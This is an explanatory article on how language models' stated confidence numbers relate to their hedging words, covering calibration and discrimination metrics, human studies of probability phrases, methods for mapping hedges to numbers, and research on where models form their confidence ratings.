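# When a Language Model's Numeric Ratings and Its Written Reasoning Disagree

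## Two ways a model says how sure it is

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, for a number, such as the probability that an answer is right, a percentage forecast, or a mark out of ten for someone's essay. The model usually gives an explanation too. It generates both as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they agree.

Suppose a user asks a model what year Finland joined the United Nations and how confident it is in the answer. The model replies that it was probably 1955, though the date may belong to one of Finland's neighbours, and ends with "Confidence: 95%". A user who relies on the number is less likely to check the date than one who relies on the sentence. A similar problem arises with a judge model, which is a language model used to score or compare other outputs. It might note that an answer about a loan counts the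 interest twice and so gets the total wrong, then give that answer 9 out of 10. This number rates quality rather than certainty, but the reader still has two conflicting assessments and no obvious rule for choosing between them.

### The outputs and their names

A stated number is a probability, percentage or rating that a model writes when asked. The model generates "95%" as ordinary text, the same way it generates "1955". Hedging language includes words that weaken a claim, such as "probably", "I think" or "might", and caveats that do the same, like the remark about Finland's neighbours. The implied confidence is the rough probability a reader infers from the wording alone. A mismatch occurs when the stated number lies outside the range readers infer from the words about the same claim. Finding that range requires a method for converting hedges into numbers.

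Reasoning models complicate the comparison because, before the final answer, they write a reasoning trace, which users sometimes see only as a summary. A trace may go back and forth between 1952 and 1955 for a page before the model answers 1955 without hedging and rates its confidence at 95%. The answer and the number then both express more certainty than the trace, so researchers have to specify whether they compared the number with the trace or the answer.

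In this literature, "verbal" or "verbalized" confidence can mean a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes numerical statements ("There is a 40% chance") from verbal ones ("It is possible"), but counts both as "verbalized uncertainty". Of the methods in the 53 publications it covers, all since 2022, 61% used numbers and only 19% considered fluent wording, where the hedge is worked into the answer as a person would do it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is, despite its title, about a rating that the model gives on request. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) more clearly uses "verbalised numerical confidence" for percentages and "linguistic confidence" for hedges. A finding that "verbal confidence" is unreliable may therefore apply only to numbers, and not to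 words like "probably".

Even among people, neither words nor numbers are an exact measure of certainty. Drawing on the linguistics literature, Ulmer and colleagues show that speakers hedge out of politeness, especially towards a superior, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. Speakers also round their numbers, so a "65% chance of rain" is often an approximation that looks exact. Terranova and colleagues found a similar habit in models, which favour multiples of five.

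### Four stand-ins for an epistemic state

Nobody can directly observe what a language model believes and how firmly, which philosophers call its epistemic state. It isn't even clear that a model has a single such state. If researchers could observe it, they could settle which output to believe. Instead, they measure proxies, for which there are four main candidates.

Correctness matters most to users and is easy to check on quiz questions, but it is only indirect evidence of the model's uncertainty. A model can guess correctly when it is unsure, or give a wrong answer with confidence because it thoroughly learned a falsehood in training. Checking whether 60% was a sensible figure for an answer also requires many answers rather than one.

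Token probabilities come from inside the model, which at each step assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes, rescaled them to sum to one, and treated the largest as the model's confidence. For free-form answers, which have no fixed set of options, they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and concluded that the result reflects the fluency of the text more than confidence in it. If a fact can be phrased in five good ways, the model may give each phrasing a low probability even when it is sure of the fact. Other researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Companies that sell access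 to their models often don't expose token probabilities or activations.

Researchers can measure agreement among repeated samples without access to the model's internals. If they ask the model the same question ten times and seven replies give 1955, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes ten times the computation, and a mistake that the model makes every time will look like certainty. Sample agreement, token probabilities and hidden activations are all internal proxies, which means they estimate the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

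The remaining candidate is the model's later behaviour, such as abstaining, looking the answer up, or dropping it when a user objects. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining. If p is the chance of being right, answering gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that states 95% and then declines to answer has acted as if its chance of being right were below 75%. But behaviour also depends on habits from training. A model that learnt never to refuse will answer however unsure it is, so the fact that it answers is very weak evidence of its confidence.

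These measures can conflict. If a popular misconception appears thousands of times in the training data, the model may repeat it in ten samples out of ten, with a token probability near one and no inclination to abstain. Both the internal proxies and the behaviour then indicate certainty, but the answer is wrong. The internal measures can also disagree with each other. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a representation of confidence forms while the model is still generating its answer, before any request for a rating, and it explains substantial variation in the rating that token probabilities do not. A stated number that differs from the token probabilities is therefore not necessarily noise, since it may reflect information they miss.

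### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two separate ways researchers compare a stated number or a hedge with correctness. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

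Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model's numeric confidence can differ widely from the confidence expressed in its wording. Suppose a model answers ten questions, rates its confidence in every answer at 90%, and gets six right. It also describes each answer as either "sure" or "unsure".

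| Wording | Stated number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 90% | 5 | 1 |
| "unsure" | 90% | 1 | 3 |

All ten stated numbers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so ECE is 0.30. Every right answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5 and the numbers can't help identify the four mistakes.

The wording does better. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In 15 pairs, the right answer is "sure" and the wrong one is "unsure", and each of these pairs counts as one. In eight pairs, both answers have the same wording, and each pair counts as half. In the remaining pair, the right answer is "unsure" and the wrong one is "sure", which counts as zero. The AUROC is therefore (15 + 4)/24, or about 0.79.

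If the model had rated every answer 60% instead of 90%, its ECE would have been zero but its AUROC still 0.5, so ratings can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The words have no ECE until someone converts them to numbers. Reading "sure" as 85% and "unsure" as 25% gives an ECE of 0.01, while reading them as 99% and 60% gives 0.23. The AUROC is 0.79 either way, because "sure" still ranks above "unsure".

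Real models show the same separation. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models and found that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally improved the discrimination of token probabilities and sample agreement but worsened their calibration. They also found that the probabilities of the answer letters had a mean ECE of 0.11 under a plain prompt, but 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedged answer and supplied examples. Asking for the hedged answer had changed the probabilities, so a study that collects everything in one prompt may not be measuring the model's ordinary uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes on hidden activations reach AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where the model's expressed confidence is near chance, so the network contained information about which answers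 were right that was missing from its output. A probe, though, learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it writes its number.

### The same split in people

Human forecasters had this problem long before language models existed. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, of the Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He proposed a table that gave each phrase a probability, such as 93%, give or take about 6, for "almost certain" and 75%, give or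 take about 12, for "probable". By that table, "probably 1955" beside 95% is a mismatch. Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the poets, objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. A companion survey by Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other phrases. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people against a similar standard scheme and found that numbers, with or without words, produced more agreement than words alone.

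The evidence leans towards words, rather than numbers, as the better record of what a person thinks. *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (Windschitl and Wells, 1996) reports three experiments comparing responses such as "very likely" with responses such as "80% chance". The verbal measures were more sensitive to manipulations of people's uncertainty in the first experiment, better predicted which uncertain options individuals preferred in the second, and better predicted what they intended to do in the third. The psychologists suggest that a request for a number prompts deliberate, rule-based reasoning, while words leave room for intuition, which may be closer to what drives many decisions. *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) describes a raffle in which participants were told they held 21 of 88 tickets, a 23.9% chance. For some, the other tickets were spread evenly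 over five rivals; for others, one rival held 52. The first group rated their chances higher on a verbal scale from 0 to 10 (6.1 against 5.3), but the groups hardly differed on a numeric scale (3.3 and 3.1).

This does not make words more accurate than numbers. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) scored people's probability judgments in words and in numbers and found virtually identical results, though people were somewhat more overconfident in words. In police-style line-ups, Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, found that high confidence went with high accuracy whether or not the verbal scale had numbers attached. The proposed mechanism, that a numeric question pushes people into an unusual way of thinking, also implies that the question should affect their next decisions. Five experiments by Windschitl (1996), in *Investigating people's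 uncertainty without changing it*, did not give the expected support.

In a later study, the verbal advantage depended on what people had been told about their risk. Stuart and colleagues (2023) had 909 people read about an invented lung infection, rate their own risk, and say whether they would take steps against it. Overall, verbal ratings correlated with those intentions at 0.51 and percentages at 0.41. The two did about equally well (0.53 and 0.51) among participants who had learnt only whether their risk was above or below average. Percentages did worse than verbal ratings among those who had read a numeric risk for the disease, and the gap was largest (0.49 and 0.31) among those who had read that the average adult's chance was 8%. Their percentages had probably stayed close to the figure they had read, whatever they felt about their own chances.

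## Turning hedges into numbers and measuring the gap

To decide whether "probably 1955" conflicts with "Confidence: 95%", researchers need to know what probability readers infer from "probably". Kent asked his colleagues, but a test of several models on thousands of questions produces far more sentences than people can rate. Researchers therefore estimate readers' answers using another language model, a table of earlier human ratings, or software trained on such ratings. Each method adds its own error, which can be as large as the mismatch researchers want to measure.

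### Estimating what a reader would infer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used a judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, to estimate implied confidence, which they call decisiveness. The judge extracted the assertion from each answer and scored its decisiveness from 0 to 1. To check the scores, the researchers rewrote 100 model answers so that each contained a hedge such as "highly likely". The judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with people's ratings in an existing survey.

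Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the survey covered only 18 phrases, and models hedge in many more ways. For a broader test, they had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and paid crowdworkers to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. They then measured how far each automatic method's scores were from the average human rating. The last column below gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss.

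| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge, with the 2024 decisiveness prompt | 278 | 17 |
| GPT-5 as judge, with a direct question | 183 | 14 |
| Small network trained on labels from the writing prompts | 85 | 9 |
| Small network trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |

A 17-point error could turn a "probably" that readers put at 70% into 87%, which would shrink its gap from a stated 95% from 25 points to 8. Changing the prompt alone removed a third of the squared error, so two studies that both used "GPT-5 as judge" may not be comparable if their prompts differed.

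All these figures probably understate the disagreement with ordinary readers. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of their most careful workers, leaving 12,762 of 50,000. This removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed some real disagreement. Of the 1,622 remaining answers, 988 expressed moderate confidence and only 64 expressed high confidence, so the test is weak evidence about near-certain wording.

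A judge model's own knowledge can also affect how it interprets a hedge. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that models give the same hedge a higher probability when the statement it is attached to matches their own knowledge, and that people are much less susceptible to this. If the question is when Finland joined the United Nations, a judge that has learned the correct date, 1955, may therefore rate "probably 1955" as more confident than "probably 1952". Hedges would then appear to separate right answers from wrong ones better than they do, because part of the judge's score would come from checking the answer. One safeguard is to hide the answer from the judge and show only the surrounding wording.

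A lexicon avoids that problem by giving each phrase a fixed value. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one compiled from psychology studies going back to 1967. It covers 115 phrases, each with an average of 336 human ratings, and assigns 0 to "impossible", 0.50 to "toss-up" and 0.99 to "definite". When an answer contains several phrases, Duan and colleagues average their values, because listeners tend to do the same.

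The lexicon is built to match average human ratings of isolated phrases, but people can read a phrase quite differently in a sentence. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which "possible" ranged from 17% to 89% and averaged 42%, and in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common. Many hedges are also missing from any list, such as "Unless I'm thinking of Norway", which expresses doubt without using any of the usual words. Terranova and colleagues checked English answers with varying degrees of confidence against a standard list of hedging terms from scientific writing, and only 67.5% contained a listed term.

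A trained mapper, like the small networks in the table, takes the whole sentence as input. Terranova and colleagues compared three kinds on 560 answers in seven languages. With so few rated examples, the best one was a lookup method that averaged the human ratings of the seven stored answers most similar to the new one. It missed the human average by 0.075, compared with 0.152 for a fine-tuned text encoder and 0.183 for a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters.

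### A range instead of a single value

All of these methods can reduce a hedge to one number, although readers rarely have one number in mind. Terranova and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest chance the model seemed to assign to its answer. The English speakers' ranges were 23 points wide on average. Decisiveness is slightly different, because it is how likely readers themselves think the answer is to be right. Someone who distrusts chatbots could think the model is sure of an answer and still doubt that answer.

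They then fitted a Beta distribution to the ranges for each answer. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a mean of α/(α + β), where α and β are two parameters that also set its width. If F(x) is the share of the curve below x, and reader i gives a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, then the share of the curve inside that range is

pᵢ = F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ).

The fitting procedure finds the α and β that maximize the sum of log pᵢ over all readers. The resulting curve has as much of its area as possible inside each reader's range, considering all readers together.

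The result allows a simple test for a mismatch. Suppose the fitted curve for "probably" is Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.70 and a central 90% range of about 0.45 to 0.90. A stated 80% is compatible with "probably" because it lies inside that range, but less than 1% of the curve lies above 95%, so "probably 1955" beside a stated 95% is a mismatch.

The test is lenient, because a vague word is compatible with many numbers. A stated 50% beside "probably" would pass, but it would fail by Kent's table, where "probable" runs from 63% to 87%. The choice of 90% is also a convention. Using the central half of the same curve instead would narrow the range to about 61% to 80%, putting a stated 80% at the edge.

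The curve can mislead when readers split into camps. A Beta distribution cannot show a separate peak for each camp in the middle of the scale, so its single peak may fall where few readers would put it. Terranova and colleagues found disconnected ranges for 11% of the answers. In English, the cause was usually one unusual reader, but readers split more evenly over "There's a chance this is correct" and over several Japanese answers with two hedges in one sentence.

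The other problem arises when all the readers' ranges share a point. A very narrow curve around that point lies almost entirely inside every range, and narrowing it further can only improve the fit. The curve's width then depends largely on where the search stops, and it may be much narrower than any reader's range. A useful check is to count how many of the readers' original ranges include the stated number.

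A curve fitted to English readers may not suit readers of other languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher values than speakers of most of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower values.

### Comparing the words with the internal proxy

The range test can show that the words and the stated number conflict, but not which better reflects the model's own uncertainty. Researchers investigate that by comparing the words with an internal proxy for the uncertainty. Agreement between the words and the proxy is called faithful expression.

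Yona and colleagues take their internal proxy from 20 repeated samples. It is the share of these replies that, in the judge's reading, don't contradict the original assertion. On 100 examples, these values correlated at 0.97 with values based on the researchers' own labels, so the judge is reliable at spotting contradictions. The faithfulness of a response with n assertions is then

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |implied confidence − internal confidence|.

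Suppose a response makes two assertions. The wording implies a confidence of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while the model's internal confidence is 0.6 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

A response can have a high average despite a serious gap. If the same response also made eight obvious assertions whose wording matched the internal values exactly, its faithfulness would rise to 0.97, even though the overconfident claim would still be there. The formula also counts only the size of a gap, not its direction, so hedging too much by 0.3 lowers the score as much as hedging too little by 0.3.

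Averaging faithfulness over many responses can also give a high score to a model that always sounds certain. Its implied confidence is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, which might be 0.9 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of 0.5.

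They treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to internal confidence. That baseline suits models that always sound certain, as all the models in their study did without special instructions. The arithmetic for ten equal bins shows that it is too low for a model that hedges everything.

| Implied confidence of the model's wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 for every answer | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.71 |
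| 0.5 for every answer | 0.75 |
| Equal to the internal confidence each time | 1.00 |

A model that described every answer as a coin flip would score 0.75 without helping users decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Those scores are poor, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could come from better-placed hedges or just from more of them. Researchers can tell the two apart by also reporting the correlation between implied and internal confidence. In the 2024 study, that correlation was weak even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

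The same arithmetic can show whether the words or the number is further from the model's internal value. Suppose "probably" implies 0.7, the model states 95%, and 14 of 20 further samples are compatible with 1955, giving an internal value of 0.7. The words match that value, while the number is 0.25 too high. If all 20 samples had been compatible with 1955, the number would have been closer than the words.

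### How models use hedges

So far, the implied confidence has come from how human readers interpret hedges. If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, a researcher could learn what the word means for that model and recover the model's confidence from it.

Models give hedging words roughly the same numbers as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for most other words were somewhat higher than people's, with the largest difference for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. In a second test, each model turned a number into a word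 and later turned that word back into a number. Most got close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) is less reassuring. It compared models such as GPT-4 with people and also found agreement at the extremes, but sharp differences on words such as "maybe". Writing for AIhub, Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while the reader takes it to mean about 65%. In both studies, the disagreement is in the middle of the scale, where most hedges are.

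Some models can also choose a suitable word for a number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a flood. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. Their calibration score measures how often the choices follow the order of the underlying values, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. This differs from the calibration against correct answers described earlier.

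OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were on average 0.08 away from the middle of the ranges experts recommend. Most of the other models, largely small open ones, were off by 0.24 to 0.41. For uncertainty about the estimate, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Nearly all the models used a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", no matter how widely the estimates were spread. Stating the key statistics in the prompt didn't help, so the problem probably wasn't arithmetic.

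A model could score about 0.37 even if it chose phrases without regard to the uncertainty. It would put about half the pairs in the right order, and the penalty for using only four of the seven phrases would cut its score from 0.5 to between 0.36 and 0.38. GPT-5.4 did better, at 0.57, when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates, which is closer to the spread visible in the list. It was still much better at describing how likely an event was than how firm the estimate was.

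A model that can translate 0.75 into "likely" may still misuse "likely" when describing its own answers, because it isn't given a probability for them. Duan and colleagues propose a method, VOCAL, for studying this kind of use. It gives each phrase a value between 0 and 1, scores an answer by the average value of its phrases, and adjusts the values until the scores fit the record of right and wrong answers as well as possible. Because some phrases are rare, it also pulls the values of similarly worded phrases together. On a set of science questions, the values learned for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were often far from the human ones.

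| Phrase | Value learned from GPT-4o's answers | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "sure" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Duan and colleagues' method fits the values to correctness, so the 0.36 mainly reflects how often answers containing "very likely" were right, and GPT-4o may have been sure of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was also among the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, all of which put the words in the same order as people did. The gap is therefore more likely to come from when GPT-4o uses "very likely" than from how it understands the phrase. This is a narrower claim than Duan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o and people mean different things by these phrases, and the evidence supports it better.

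Some of the values were probably learned from little data. The value for "likely" is exactly zero, which is hard to believe, and "can" and "reasonable to assume" have the same value as "very likely". Increasing the number of training questions from 100 to 500 raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60.

Even so, learned values were more useful than the human lexicon. On grade-school maths problems, scoring GPT-4o's hedges by the lexicon gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, while learned values raised it to about 0.6. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on the science questions. Models seem to share some hedging habits that differ from human ones.

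Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested more directly whether models have a private but consistent vocabulary, by comparing hedges with an estimate of the model's internal confidence instead of with correctness. They define a phrase's "marker internal confidence" as the average of this estimate, again from repeated samples, over all the sentences in which the model uses the phrase. They also count the absence of a hedge as a marker. They calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 datasets and assessed their stability with seven metrics.

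| Metric | What it measures | Range over the 13 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | Error when a marker's average predicts the confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.11 |
| CD-MAE | The same error when the average comes from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.26 |
| M-AvgCV | Relative variation in one marker's average across datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.18 |
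| D-AvgCV | Relative variation among the averages of different markers within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.16 |
| MRC | Correlation between the rankings of markers in different datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 | 0.83 |
| MAC | Correlation between markers' averages and accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MCC | Correlation between markers' averages and cMFG across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 | −0.21 |

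A model with a consistent private vocabulary would have low errors in the first two rows, little variation in the third and a lot in the fourth. Within one dataset, the errors are fairly low. They rise when the averages come from another dataset, and for GPT-5 they more than double, so a researcher who learned what "I think" implies on medical questions could not safely apply it to history. The averages for different markers are also close together, so "probably" and "possibly" may reflect much the same internal confidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors but also one of the smallest differences between markers, which may be the main reason its confidence is easy to predict.

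The high rank correlations depend heavily on the unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is more dependable evidence than the choice of hedge. Turning "probably" into 0.70 and "possibly" into 0.42 can add precision that the model's usage doesn't support.

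### Mismatches that are only apparent

A stated number can fall outside the range for a hedge without contradicting it, often because the hedge applies to a different claim. Yona and colleagues give the example of a response that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, with "I think" and "I'm not sure", that he was born in 1961. The doubt applies only to the year. If the model had put 99% on his being a politician, a method that scored the whole response would wrongly report a mismatch. Splitting the response into assertions solves this, as long as the researcher also knows which assertion the number refers to. A caveat can also be about the question. "It depends what you mean by joined" may express doubt about the user's meaning, while a stated 95% applies to the most natural reading.

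Other caveats concern how much evidence supports the estimate. Two forecasters may both give a 70% chance of rain, one from a thousand similar days and the other from ten. The second has good reason to call this a rough figure, though 70% can still be the best single estimate. Strength of evidence is the second quality that the models in the risk-communication study had to describe, and they did it badly, so a phrase such as "somewhat uncertain" beside a forecast may carry little information.

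This explanation has a limit, because the number should already reflect the doubt. Suppose a model thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. Its overall probability is then 77.5%, so if it writes 95% and adds that the true figure could easily be 60%, its number and its text really do disagree.

Politeness can also lower the implied confidence. Models trained on human writing may soften claims as people do, especially in languages such as Japanese, where softened statements are normal. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that models might choose cautious words about cancer or floods because caution is appropriate there, though they acknowledge that this is hard to distinguish from miscalibration. Their data offer little support for the idea, since they found no consistent difference between high-stakes and low-stakes topics. A researcher can test for politeness by keeping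 the question the same and changing only who is asking or how serious the topic is. If the wording softens while the number and the sampled answers stay the same, the hedge probably reflects politeness.

Boilerplate is the easiest kind to detect. A sentence such as "I can make mistakes, so please check important information" may appear under every answer, right or wrong, so it has no bearing on any particular claim. Treating it as a hedge would create a mismatch with every high number the model gives. Researchers can find such sentences by checking whether they appear about as often when the sampled answers agree as when they conflict. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that confident phrases such as "I'm confident" can be automatic too, since the answers whose wording fitted the internal proxy worst tended to contain markers with high average confidence. The number beside such a phrase may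 be the better guide.

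## How a model arrives at its stated number

Whether a stated number deserves more trust than a hedge depends partly on how the model produces it. The first clue is that models favour a handful of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100.

### A few favourite values

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used eight values across the whole dataset (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were 95. They found similar clustering on three other datasets, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on a scale from 0 to 9.

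Suppose a company accepts the labels with the highest ratings and sends the rest to human reviewers. On the film reviews, sending 23.6% of the labels to reviewers left the accepted ones 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company would also have to send every label at the next rating value, raising the share reviewed to 39.7%, because there is no threshold in between.

An accuracy–rejection curve plots the accuracy of the accepted labels against the share rejected, and researchers often compare methods by the area under it (AUARC). When a model uses only a few distinct ratings, the curve has few points, and the area depends on how researchers fill the gaps between them. Suppose a model gets 80% of its labels right and rates them all 95. The ratings give no basis for choosing which labels to reject, so accuracy stays at 80% until every label is rejected, when by convention it counts as 100%.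 A stepwise curve stays flat at 80% and has an area of 0.80. A straight line from 80% to 100% has an area of 0.90, which overstates how well the ratings identify wrong labels.

Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated the area both ways for five methods and averaged the results over their four datasets.

| Source of the confidence | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled labels | 0.808 | 0.683 |
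| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated number | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Sample agreement falls from first place to last, because four samples allow only a few levels of agreement. Token probabilities vary almost continuously, so their score doesn't change.

Some of the missing detail is still available when the model writes its number. It may write 95 while giving other digits a substantial probability, and the usual method ignores those alternatives. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate an average:

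confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d),

where each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes 95 for two labels and is certain of the 5 in both. For the first label it gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, so the weighted confidence is 88 + 5 = 93. For the second it gives 9 a probability of 1, and the result is 95. Two identical ratings have become different ones.

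The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit come from a run in which the model had already written 9 as the tens digit, and they might differ after an 8. The formula also works only where token probabilities are available.

On the film reviews, weighting turned eight distinct values into 630, and the company in the example could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated numbers, with a quarter of the computation. But the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Rounding to favourite values explains why thresholds are hard to set, but not why the ratings are badly calibrated or separate right labels from wrong ones so weakly, so those problems must arise earlier in the computation.

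### Where the rating forms

A model might not assess its answer until it reaches the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it on request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests both explanations and favours the second, which it calls cached retrieval.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break. A request followed to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and the prompt ended with "Confidence:". The line break matters because a model's activations at any token can depend only on the text before it. At the line break the model has read the answer but not the request, so any confidence information there cannot be a response to the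 request. (The prompt does open by telling the model that it will see an earlier answer of its own, which may hint at a review.)

The first test was activation steering. The researchers subtracted the average activations for answers the model had rated low from the average for answers it had rated high. They then added or subtracted this difference at a single token while the model processed other questions. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the final rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Doing it at the colon after "Confidence", where the model produces its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Doing it at the token just after the line break had no effect.

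Steering shows that a change at the line break can alter the rating, but not that the model normally uses the information there. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations for the answer with an average over other trials, which removed the model's information about the answer. High ratings fell to the lowest label. The researchers then used a technique called activation patching. They restored the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, and the ratings partly recovered.

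The line break carries information about confidence as well as content, so it holds more than a copy of the answer for the model to assess later. The researchers tested this by moving the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings caused only a little general disruption.

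The last test traced how information about the answer reaches the rating. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one, and researchers can block attention between chosen positions. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token, so the model was not assessing the answer afresh at the colon. With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. This order fits information moving from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

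That path is not the only one, since about four in five ratings did not change under either block. With the original long prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, and the researchers suggest that the information travelled through the roughly one hundred tokens in between. The main findings held for ratings from 0 to 100, for maths and general-knowledge questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where disrupting the line break alone made little difference. Its long reasoning trace seems to hold the same information in many places.

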